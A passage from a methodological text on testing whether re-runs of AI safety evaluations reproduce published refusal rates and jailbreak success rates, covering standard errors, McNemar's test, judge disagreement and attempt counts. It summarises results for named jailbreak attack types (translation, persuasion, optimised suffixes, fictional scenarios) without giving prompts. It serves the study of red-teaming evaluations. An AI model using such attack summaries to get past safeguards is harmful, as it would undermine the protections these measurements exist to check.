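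P is also informative only when a reasonable number of systems are compared. Two unrelated rankings of two systems agree half the time, and two unrelated rankings of three systems agree completely one time in six. Lorandi and Belz found the same order in all 13 comparisons of their single-target systems, but these compared the same two systems on different measures. Some of the original differences were tiny, such as 79.7% against 79.4% for variety of wording, and the original researchers had not tested whether any were statistically significant.

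Belz compares orders because papers state their conclusions in too many different ways to compare directly. But a safety paper may also make a claim about the level of a rate, which cannot be checked with P or a rank correlation. *RecourseBench* (2026), which tests methods for advising people how to reverse an automated decision, uses CV* for the scores and verifies the original papers' claims separately. A safety team could do the same by listing the original claims, including any about levels, before the re-run and then counting how many hold.

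## How much of the difference is chance

Part of the difference between an original result and its re-run is usually due to chance, and none of the statistics described so far separates that part from the effect of errors in the reproduction. The size of the chance part depends mainly on the number of prompts and on whether both runs used the same ones.

### The standard error of a rate

If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the usual standard error of the refusal rate is

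standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a refusal rate of 80% on 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of runs, each on a fresh set of 200 similar prompts, would land within 5.5 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true rate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

The difference between two rates has a larger standard error than either rate, because both vary. If the runs are independent, their variances add up:

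standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If two runs use 200 prompts each and have rates near 80%, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The gap would have to exceed 7.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 prompts each, the threshold is 11.1 points, and with 500 it is 5.0. A smaller gap is compatible with chance, but establishing agreement requires an equivalence test.

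### Running the same prompts twice

The formula for independent runs accounts for chance in both the selection of test prompts and the responses of the model and the judge. In a re-run on the same prompts, only the responses vary by chance.

Suppose a model always refuses 160 of 200 prompts and never refuses the other 40. Every run gives a refusal rate of exactly 80%, so the re-run error is zero, although the formula gives 2.8 points. Now suppose the model always refuses 120 prompts and refuses each of the other 80 half the time. The average rate is again 80%, but two runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 from the independent formula.

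In general, give each prompt i its own probability of refusal, pᵢ. Then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ across prompts

Only the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) contributes to the chance difference between two runs on the same prompts. The more pᵢ varies across prompts, the more the independent formula overstates that difference.

Treating all attempts as independent can greatly overstate the variation due to chance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding model that attempted 128 programming tasks four times in each of two sessions. It solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. It failed 83 tasks in all eight attempts and solved 10 in all eight, so only the other 35 contribute to the estimate of chance variation. The standard error for one session is 1.75 percentage points if all attempts are treated as independent,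 but 1.01 if it is calculated from the variation within tasks. The same arithmetic applies to refusals.

Using the wrong formula can reverse a conclusion. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 100 harmful prompts, written in lookalike characters. The refusal rates were 91%, 91%, 93% and 99%, a spread of 8 points. The researchers then simulated how much the rates would differ if the four models were identical. When the simulation treated the runs as independent, the spread was not significant (p = 0.12), as an earlier draft of the paper reported. When it let some prompts be harder than others for all four models, the same spread was significant (p = 0.03).

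The independent formula is still right if the re-run uses new prompts, or if the aim is to estimate the refusal rate for similar requests outside the test set. It can also give too narrow a range. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) sampled one attack repeatedly at temperature one in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. They report a standard deviation in harm score of 0.7 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 8.5 for Mistral Large 2. The public test set has 264 tasks, so independent variation in their scores would give the average a standard deviation of at most about 3 points. If 8.5 is the standard deviation of whole runs, something must have affected many tasks at once.

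### One result and one re-run

Inspect Evals' re-run of *FORTRESS* produced a risk score of 58.5 ± 3.6, compared with the published 59.4, and an over-refusal score of 2.3 ± 1.3, compared with 0.76. The over-refusal scores are consistent with three refusals in 132 prompts in the re-run and one in the published result. A rate of three in 132 has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the ± figures are apparently standard errors and not 95% intervals, which would be about twice as wide.

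For over-refusal, the difference is 1.5 points and its standard error is also 1.5, but the counts are small enough to require an exact calculation. If four refusals fell at random among the prompts of two equal-sized runs, they would split three to one or more unevenly 62% of the time, so the threefold increase is no evidence that anything changed.

The published risk score can reasonably be assumed to have the same standard error of 3.6, since the model and prompts were the same. That gives the difference a standard error of 5.1 and a 95% interval from −10.9 to +9.1 points. The interval is probably too wide because both runs used the same prompts, but estimating by how much would require repeated runs or the published scores for each prompt. The two scores are close, but they could easily have come out this close even if the re-run's true score were 5 points higher.

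The developers also ran three subdomains separately.

| Subdomain | Prompts | Risk score, re-run | Risk score, published | Difference | Over-refusal, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 87 | 60.0 ± 4.1 | 59.7 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Political violence | 31 | 57.1 ± 7.9 | 63.4 | −6.3 | 0.0 |
| Illegal weapons | 9 | 66.1 ± 10.1 | 67.9 | −1.8 | 0.0 |

The 6-point gap for political violence looks the most worrying, but it is smaller than the standard error of the re-run alone.

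Over-refusal was zero in all three subdomains, although the run on the whole domain had about three refusals. The subdomain and domain prompts overlap but are not identical, because some prompts are listed in the dataset under a different domain from the one in the paper. Either the refused prompts were outside the subdomain sets, or the model answered them the next time. If the model answered them, the score fell by 2.3 points between two runs by the same team, which is more than the gap between the team's score and the paper's.

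The developers report these zeros as "0.0 ± 0.0", which is what the formula gives when there are no refusals, but the true rates are still uncertain. With no refusals in 87 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3.4% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), and with none in nine prompts it could be as high as 28%.

Limits of agreement cannot be calculated from a single pair of results, because the standard deviation they depend on requires dividing by the number of pairs minus one, which is zero. A single pair also has no variance or covariance, so the concordance formula gives 0 whenever the two results differ, whether by 0.1 points or by 50. The three subdomains provide three pairs of risk scores, which give limits of agreement of −9.2 and +4.0, but each limit has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the limits are useless.

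### Thirty attacks

Across the thirty attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, the differences between reported and reproduced rates had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. By the same formula, if every rate came from 50 prompts, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, enough to account for most of the disagreement. With 520 prompts, the full AdvBench list, chance would produce only 2.1 points, and most of the disagreement would need another explanation.

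The paper's table of results doesn't list prompt counts, but the rates suggest what some of them were. Of the 23 reproduced rates on AdvBench, 16 are whole even percentages, as all of them would be with exactly 50 prompts. Some of the others fit slightly smaller sets, such as 38 of 48 (79.2%) or 43 of 49 (87.8%), perhaps because the program dropped requests whose calls kept failing. The seven rates on JailbreakBench fit 31 or 32 prompts. Only 12 of the 23 original AdvBench rates are even percentages, so many of the original teams probably used more prompts.

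The table includes a mixed case based on these clues. This case assumes 50 or 32 prompts for each re-run, 50 for each of the 12 originals with even percentages, 100 for each JailbreakBench original and 520 for each of the rest.

| Prompts behind each rate | Expected standard deviation | Share of the observed variance | Standard deviation left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7 | 67% | 4.7 |
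| Mixed, inferred from the rates | 6.2 | 56% | 5.4 |
| 520 | 2.1 | 6% | 8.0 |

Under the mixed assumption, chance accounts for a little over half of the variance. Real differences between the programs, judges or models would then have a standard deviation of about 5 points. This figure may be too low, because the formula treats the runs as independent and some re-runs probably used the same prompts as the originals. But if the original run used all 520 prompts and the re-run used 50 of them, most of the scatter from choosing prompts remains, because the re-run's result still depends on which 50 were chosen.

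The number of prompts matters even more for individual attacks. If every rate were based on 50 prompts, only SATA-MLM's difference of +20.0 points would exceed 1.96 standard errors, and one or two of thirty faithful re-runs should differ by that many standard errors by chance. ISA's shortfall of 16 points would be 1.7 standard errors. If every rate were based on 520 prompts, 18 of the 30 differences would be significant. Fang and colleagues repaired programs that fell more than 10 points short, but a faithful copy of an attack with a moderate success rate could easily fall that far short on 50 prompts.

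### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Repeated runs directly measure how much results vary by chance. Larsen ran four models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 responses. On average across the models, 7.8% of prompts changed label at least once in the five runs at temperature zero, compared with 19.4% at temperature one. Over all 20 runs, the share was between 18% and 28%, depending on the model.

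These rates depend partly on the number of runs, because each additional run gives a prompt another chance to flip, and a re-run gives only two runs to compare. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature one, 23.6% of prompts flipped across five runs, but on average 92.6% of a prompt's responses had the most common label, so two runs would disagree on roughly 10% to 15% of prompts. At temperature zero, they would disagree on 2% to 3%.

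The overall rate varies much less, because many of these disagreements cancel out. If a share d of n prompts change label by chance alone, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of √(d/n). For Llama's 876 prompts at temperature one, that is at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from the formula that treats the two rates as independent.

Larsen also measured how often the label from a single run matches the majority label across repeated runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched 92.5% of the time with all temperatures pooled, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. The last two figures are somewhat high because each run is compared with a majority of five that includes it. The majority label, which Larsen calls "ground truth", is only the model's most common behaviour as one judge labelled it. The 92.5% figure also does not mean that a refusal rate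 from one run is off by 7.5 points.

Part of the instability comes from the labels. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced the average flip rate over 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance reduced it to 17.8%. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 154 prompts matched character for character across all five seeds, but the judge's labels differed on nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened on one prompt of 643.

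Larsen leaves open whether larger models give more consistent results. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested newer and mostly larger models in *V³AST-Bench*. They gave coding agents tasks with a built-in hazard, such as a malicious package to install, and ran each task four times. A program checked whether the harm had occurred, so a language model's judgement does not add to the variation between runs. The table covers five of their eleven models. Its last two columns, and the share of mixed outcomes, are calculated from their published counts.

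| Model | Average harm rate | Tasks with mixed outcomes | Standard deviation between runs | Predicted, independent formula | Predicted, variation within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 12% | 0.64 | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 12% | 0.94 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.0% | 16% | 0.40 | 1.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.7% | 21% | 1.22 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.92 |

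A standard deviation from four runs is very imprecise, so single rows are weak evidence. Across all eleven models, however, the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points, close to the 0.75 predicted from the variation within tasks and about half the 1.52 predicted by the independent formula. All eleven standard deviations were below the independent formula's prediction. The rates vary little between runs partly because each is calculated from 622 to 1,013 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. With 100 combinations, the same behaviour would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points.

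Newer models' results still vary between runs of the same task, with 12% to 30% of tasks having mixed outcomes in only four runs. Counting a task as harmful if any of its four runs was harmful would raise the rate for Opus 4.8 from 19.1% to 25.4%.

There is less evidence on plain refusals in recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) started with 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks and found that between 9 and 144 of them, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers. These counts come from partway through a filtering process, so they don't give an instability rate for all 7,664 prompts.

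### Comparing two runs prompt by prompt

If both teams kept the label for every prompt, they can cross-tabulate the two sets of labels. The table shows the expected result for the model described earlier, which always refuses 120 prompts and refuses each of the other 80 half the time.

| | Refused in re-run | Not refused in re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in original | 140 | 20 | 160 |
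| Not refused in original | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both runs have a refusal rate of 80%, yet 40 prompts changed label, and the model answered only 20 of the original 40 again.

The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of prompts with the same label in both runs. Here it is (140 + 20)/200, or 80%. But two runs that each refused a random 80% of the prompts would already agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa allows for this:

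kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.38. The runs covered 38% of the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

Kappa is unstable when one label is rare, as with over-refusal. The model refused one prompt in the original FORTRESS run and three in the re-run, which may or may not include the original one. If they do, percent agreement is 98.5% and kappa is 0.49. If they don't, percent agreement is 97.0% and kappa is −0.01. Because a single prompt accounts for this difference, the counts are more useful than either statistic.

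McNemar's test checks for a change in the refusal rate, using only the prompts whose labels changed. If chance alone changed them, each was equally likely to change in either direction. With b prompts refused only in the original and c refused only in the re-run, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which a team compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the table, b and c are both 20, so the statistic is 0 and p is 1. This gives no evidence of a shift in the rate, but the test is not designed to detect the 40 changed labels.

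Suppose instead that 28 prompts changed from refusal to an answer and 12 changed the other way. The refusal rate falls from 80% to 72%, and McNemar's statistic is 6.4 (p = 0.01). The formula for independent runs gives p = 0.06 for the same two rates. A team that had only the rates would probably attribute the fall to chance, even though the labels for each prompt give good evidence of a real change.

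Zhang and colleagues used the test to compare two models on the same 100 prompts. The labels differed on seven prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B refused all seven while Qwen 2.5 7B refused none (p = 0.016). When they compared two training stages of another model, the labels differed on five prompts, all in the same direction (p = 0.06). The exact version of the test can reach the 5% level only if the labels differ on at least six prompts.

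Prompt-level labels are available for some evaluations. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford group, gives results for 81 models on each of the 450 prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. A team that re-ran the test on one of those models could build a two-by-two table of original and new labels, provided it labelled responses in the same way. The original researchers used a four-level scale, while Inspect Evals' *XSTest* counts full and partial refusals together.

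### Other reproductions of refusal rates

Published re-runs of two more benchmarks allow a comparison. Princeton University's HAL team ran AgentHarm on six models and lists the results in *AgentHarm Benchmark*. Only GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B can be compared, because Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test the other four models or tested different versions of them. The original refusal rates come from 264 tasks, while all six of the HAL team's rates are consistent with 176 tasks. Inspect Evals' *The Art of Saying No* reports a re-run of CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that models should decline, along with 379 contrasting requests that they should answer. The table shows the share of these 379 requests that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not comply with, as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo in the re-run. The standard errors in the last column assume independent runs.

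| Evaluation | Model | Original | Re-run | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, harmless prompts | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 16.5% | −5.5 | 3.8 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 80.1% | −11.1 | 3.5 |
| CoCoNot, contrast set | GPT-4 | 2.6% | 3.7% | +1.1 | 1.3 |
| CoCoNot, contrast set, system prompt | GPT-4 | 5.3% | 11.6% | +6.3 | 2.0 |
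| CoCoNot, contrast set | GPT-4o | 1.6% | 17.1% | +15.5 | 2.0 |
| CoCoNot, contrast set, system prompt | GPT-4o | 1.6% | 18.2% | +16.6 | 2.1 |

Chance can explain the differences for FORTRESS, for GPT-4 without a system prompt and, less convincingly, for GPT-4o mini. It cannot explain the two differences for GPT-4o, which are about eight standard errors. Inspect Evals lists different model versions as a suspected cause. The choice of judge clearly matters too, because the 17.1% result falls to 4.2% when GPT-4 is the judge.

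The Llama result is harder to assess. The original paper gives a refusal rate of 91.2% in its table but 88.3% in its text, so the difference is either −11.1 or −8.2 points. The HAL team also used a "Turbo" version of the model. The standard error is uncertain too, because AgentHarm presents each harmful behaviour in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint. If a model always treated the four alike, 264 tasks would carry no more information than 66, and the standard error would double to 7 points. But if the re-run used a subset of the original tasks, the shared tasks would reduce the standard error. Only the task-level labels could show which effect is larger.

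Two of the models whose versions changed between the AgentHarm runs gave closer results than either unchanged model. GPT-4o went from 48.9% to 47.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 85.2% to 88.1%. A small difference can therefore come from comparing two different models that happen to refuse at similar rates.

XSTest is now poorly suited to detecting disagreement between original and reproduced results, because recent models refuse almost none of its harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that six models each gave written refusals to between one and seven of the 250 prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). If the original run had one refusal, an independent re-run would need at least eight for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

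## Whether both runs measured the same thing

The reported and reproduced results can differ by more than chance would explain and still both be right, if the two runs measured different things. For example, the second team may have used a different judge, allowed more attempts per request or tested a newer version of the model. Bias, limits of agreement and the other statistics then reflect the change in procedure as much as the quality of the reproduction.

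### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues liken success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. If a higher share of patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the standard one, that would not show the new treatment was better. The two rates estimate different quantities, so a larger trial would not help. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

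One published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat fails the first condition because it compares an 89% success rate for the best of 392 attempts with a 31% success rate for a single attempt. The gap could reflect a better attack, more attempts or both.

The second condition can fail even if both runs use the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack truly succeeds on half the requests against each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the expected measured success rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. It labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones on the first model as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. A re-run on an updated model could have the same problem if the update changed how the model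 words its refusals.

Defenders of matched-setting reproduction can reply that it avoids such comparisons. Fang and colleagues matched each paper's settings as closely as they could and kept its definition of success, so the two rates in each pair should estimate the same quantity, even if that quantity differs between pairs. This answers the first objection well wherever the matching succeeded. It also partly answers the second, because the rates can agree even when the judge is invalid, as long as it makes the same mistakes in both runs. Both rates may then be far from the true one.

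Researchers also can't match settings that nobody wrote down. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate was 77% with Meta's recommended chat template (the text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends) and 85% with a popular software library's default template. Storing the model's weights less precisely lowered the 77% to 71%, and leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but if a paper gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which of these four set-ups it used.

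If the model and the judge are commercial, two runs could differ in both even when their records are complete and list identical settings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) left commercial models out of its study of judges, partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) gives a similar warning about judges that run on a company's servers.

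### Three judges and eight attacks

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They used the same 50 harmful requests on each model, giving 150 cases per attack, and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching looks only for refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5 as successful attacks. The language model Qwen3-30B scores how specific and convincing each answer is, with refusals scoring zero, and uses the same 0.5 threshold.

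The table shows the number of successes out of 150, calculated from the published rates.

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely spoken languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Revision by an attacking model | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Repeated rephrasing | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| Fictional scenario | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Optimised suffix | 99 | 32 | 40 |
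| Genetic search for prompts | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Examples of harmful answers | 21 | 2 | 23 |

Translation is the most successful attack when scored by keyword matching or the classifier, but the least successful when scored by the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone either. The classifier's strictness doesn't consistently fall between that of the other two methods, since it counted no successes for the fictional scenario and the Qwen3 judge counted 56.

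If the keyword results were the original and the Qwen3 results the re-run, the bias would be −41.5 points. The limits of agreement would be −105 and +22 points, and the lower limit is impossible because no difference can exceed 100 points. Spearman's rank correlation would be −0.46, so attacks that did well by one judge tended to do badly by the other. Eight attacks are too few for a precise figure, but the results disagree this much even though no attack was re-run.

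The comparison reflects how responses were chosen as well as how they were judged, because four of the attacks produced several responses per request and each procedure had its own rule for choosing among them. Nguyen and colleagues write that all three procedures used the same set of responses, but also that the thesis behind the paper does not fully specify which ones each judge received. They add that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, because the judges may define success differently.

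In a much larger comparison by Beyer and colleagues, two widely used judges labelled the same 5.27 million responses. The success rates based on their labels differed by up to 25 points for individual attacks and 24 points for individual models. Subtracting the average difference between the judges would therefore leave large errors for some attacks and models.

Refusal rates seem to depend less on the judge than rates of harmful answers do. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two language models judge the same responses from 21 open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judges put over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71% on one benchmark, but harmful answers to toxic prompts at 0.11% and 1.12%. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' rates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful answers. Kappa for over-refusal was also high, at 0.85. It is usually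 easier to tell whether a model declined than whether a partial answer with a disclaimer is harmful. There are exceptions, such as the re-run of CoCoNot, in which GPT-4o's rate depended heavily on the judge.

One of the two researchers also checked 50 responses on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge 47 times and with the other 41 times. The counts cannot both be right, because they add up to 88 and the researcher could agree with at most one judge on each response. The check is little help in deciding which judge to trust.

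Human labels are the usual way to decide. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 of them for responses to five attacks and found that four automated judges did little better than chance. However, another judge had already labelled every response in the sample harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The four judges are probably much more accurate across all responses.

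Schwinn and colleagues suggest correcting a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its successes that humans confirm. A reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50% would give 30%. This removes false successes but does not add the real ones that the judge missed, so the true rate could be higher. A fuller correction follows from the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the effect of judge errors:

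true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a judge counts 90% of successes and 20% of failures as successes, an observed success rate of 27% corrects to (27 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 10%. To use this formula, a team also needs people to label some of the responses that the judge counted as failures. It needs separate labels for each attack and model because the judge's error rates differ between them.

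### The number of attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The success rates from a one-attempt study and a 90-attempt re-run would therefore differ by almost 59 percentage points, even though the attack is the same.

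This gap would recur in every run, and adding prompts would only measure it more precisely, so it isn't noise. Its size also depends on p, so it isn't a constant bias that a single correction could remove. Going from one attempt to 90 adds about 8 points if p is 0.1%, 59 points if it is 1%, 90 points if it is 10% and 50 points if it is 50%. Across thirty attacks with different mismatches in attempts, these gaps would widen the limits of agreement, and a reader could easily mistake them for random variation.

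The formula also can't convert an average one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate. Suppose one attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance on every request. Both have an average one-attempt rate of 20%, but after 90 attempts the first is still at 20% and the second is almost at 100%.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 unaltered requests under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

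Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In their main test on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues allowed one response per request for the fictional scenario and up to 25 for the rephrasing attack, across five separate searches. The fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests and rephrasing on 64%, as scored by the Qwen3 judge. When they allowed up to five responses for each attack, with a single search for rephrasing, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%.

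Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide by the formula for independent runs, although Nguyen and colleagues ran each set-up only once. They caution that the rephrasing attack lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, so fewer attempts may not fully explain its fall. The fictional scenario gives a cleaner comparison. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have succeeded on 85% of requests rather than 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

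Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors were independent, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if no response was harmful. The effect of a lenient judge therefore depends on the number of attempts, and can be small with one attempt but dominate the result with many.

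Using one judge for every attack does not solve this. Fang and colleagues ran their thirty attacks against ten models with a single judge, but each attack kept its own default settings, including the number of attempts.

### Inflated rates and the sign of the bias

Several researchers argue that published success rates are too high, in which case re-runs would give lower rates and the bias would be negative. An early case was a 2023 paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into a little-spoken language. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) describe trying to reproduce its main example. The first few sentences of GPT-4's answer resembled the published excerpt, and they thought the replication had worked, but the rest of the answer was too vague to be useful.

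The same group's research paper, by Souly and colleagues, describes the responses they obtained as generally vacuous or incoherent. It gives no success rate for the re-test, so the difference between the two results can't be calculated. It also lists the original among studies that counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. The two teams may therefore have seen much the same behaviour but classified it differently.

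Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks on three models, and most scored well below their published rates. The gap doesn't show how much the published rates were inflated, because the new scores are averages of graded marks rather than shares of successes, and the prompts and many of the models differed from the original ones. Their comparison of nine automated judges with human labels for 1,361 responses is better evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, matching refusal phrases gave scores 48 points too high on average and OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores 16 points too low, while one version of their own judge was within about 1 point. If a re-run changes the judge, the expected direction of the bias therefore depends on which judge it replaces.

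They also found that attacks that overcome refusals tend to make the model less capable, which is one reason refusal-based judges overrate some attacks more than others. Bowen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score on a general knowledge test fell from 75% to below 15% when they disguised the questions with one kind of encoding.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, make the most direct claim, that published attack success rates are "systematically inflated". They tested four attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with two judges and five random seeds. They required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they compared. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave consistent verdicts, the stricter rule made no difference.

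The fall does not show that single verdicts are too high on average. Suppose 70 of 100 responses always pass the judge, 20 pass half the time and 10 never pass. A single verdict on each gives 80% on average, and requiring ten passes in a row gives 70%. A faithful re-run with single verdicts would also average 80%, so the expected bias is zero. It would be negative only if the second team adopted the stricter rule, which measures how reliably an attack succeeds rather than how often. Monteuuis and colleagues say that a published 70% could come out at 50% or 85% in a replication, which describes scatter rather than bias.

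Their paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect and the sample size. The introduction says that a higher judge temperature inflates single-verdict rates by up to 54 points, but the results section reports the 54 points as a fall under the ten-verdict rule. One passage mentions 10 prompts and another 1,000, so it is hard to tell how precise the figures are.

There are two better reasons to expect a negative bias. First, many attacks search for a prompt until one succeeds, and some of those successes are lucky. A team that re-tests only the winning prompts should see a lower success rate, whereas a team that repeats the whole search will have similar luck again. Second, Beyer and colleagues note that most papers report the settings that gave the highest success rate. Regression to the mean should lower that rate in a re-run.

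The thirty re-runs by Fang and colleagues show little sign of either effect. Their bias was near zero. Even without the repairs to weak programs, it would have been compatible with slight inflation or none, but not with inflation of 12 points. However, Fang and colleagues repeated the searches and tried to use the original judges, so their re-runs would have reproduced any inflation from a lenient judge or a generous number of attempts, and the near-zero bias is not evidence against it.

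### Splitting a difference into judge and generation parts

A team that changed the judge can work out how much of the difference between the original and reproduced results came from that change. It first scores the saved responses from the original run with both judges. The responses are identical, so any difference between the two rates is due to the judges. It then generates new responses and scores them with the new judge. The difference between the new judge's rates on the saved and new responses comes from generation, which includes the attack program, the model and chance. These two differences add up to the total difference between the runs.

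In an invented example, two teams each run an attack on the same 200 requests, with one attempt per request. The original team reports a success rate of 60%. The second team uses a different judge and gets 38%.

| | Original judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| New responses | 114 (57%) | 76 (38%) |

The reproduced result is 22 points lower than the original. Changing the judge accounts for 15 of those points (60% to 45% on the original responses), and generating new responses accounts for the other 7 (45% to 38%). Without rescoring the original responses, the second team might have concluded that the attack had largely failed to reproduce.

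The judge part and the generation part of the difference each have their own uncertainty. Suppose 34 of the original responses count as successes only under the original judge and 4 only under the new one. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 23.7 (p < 0.001), so the judges clearly differ. Suppose also that, under the new judge, 37 requests succeeded only in the original run and 23 only in the re-run. The statistic is then 3.3 (p = 0.07), so chance could explain the generation part.

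The bottom left cell lets the team do the same calculation in the other order. With the original judge, new responses lower the rate by 3 points (60% to 57%), and changing the judge then lowers it by 19 (57% to 38%). The two orders disagree because the judges differ more on the new responses than on the old ones. Neither order is more correct, so the team should report both, or average them to get −17 points for the judge and −5 for generation. A large disagreement between the orders is a reason to read the responses, since the new ones may be a kind that one judge handles badly.

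When the original responses are lost, a team can still use the second order if it can run the original judge, because this order needs only the published rate and the new responses scored by both judges. Neither order shows which judge is right. To find out, people have to label a sample of the responses, and Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 for each new attack or defence.

If the number of attempts also changed, the team should first cut the longer run down to the length of the shorter one. With simple repeated sampling, it can do this by counting only the first five of 25 saved responses per request. If the attack divides its attempts among several parallel searches, the team would have to run it again with the smaller limit. If the original program stopped as soon as its judge marked a response as a success, a stricter judge may reject that response, and there are no later attempts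 that might have passed. Rescoring would then make the success rate under the new judge too low and overstate how much of the difference between the runs is due to the change of judge.

The generation difference includes the effect of any change in the model. To measure that effect separately, the team can run its own program on both the old and new versions and score all the responses with one judge. If the company has withdrawn the old version, the team can still measure the effect of the judge, but it can't tell how much of the remaining difference came from the new model and how much from its own program.

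## How close is close enough

After allowing for chance and changes in procedure, a team still has to decide whether the remaining difference is small enough to call agreement. This requires an equivalence margin (the largest difference that will count as agreement) and a test of whether the data rule out a larger difference.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show agreement

Many researchers set no margin for agreement and only test whether two results differ significantly. If they don't, the researchers report that the results agree. Suppose a model refuses 16 of 20 harmful prompts in the original run and 12 of 20 new ones in the re-run. The refusal rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.16), because 20 prompts per run are too few to detect even a 20-point gap reliably. A team using this test could therefore report agreement in almost any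 reproduction by running fewer prompts.

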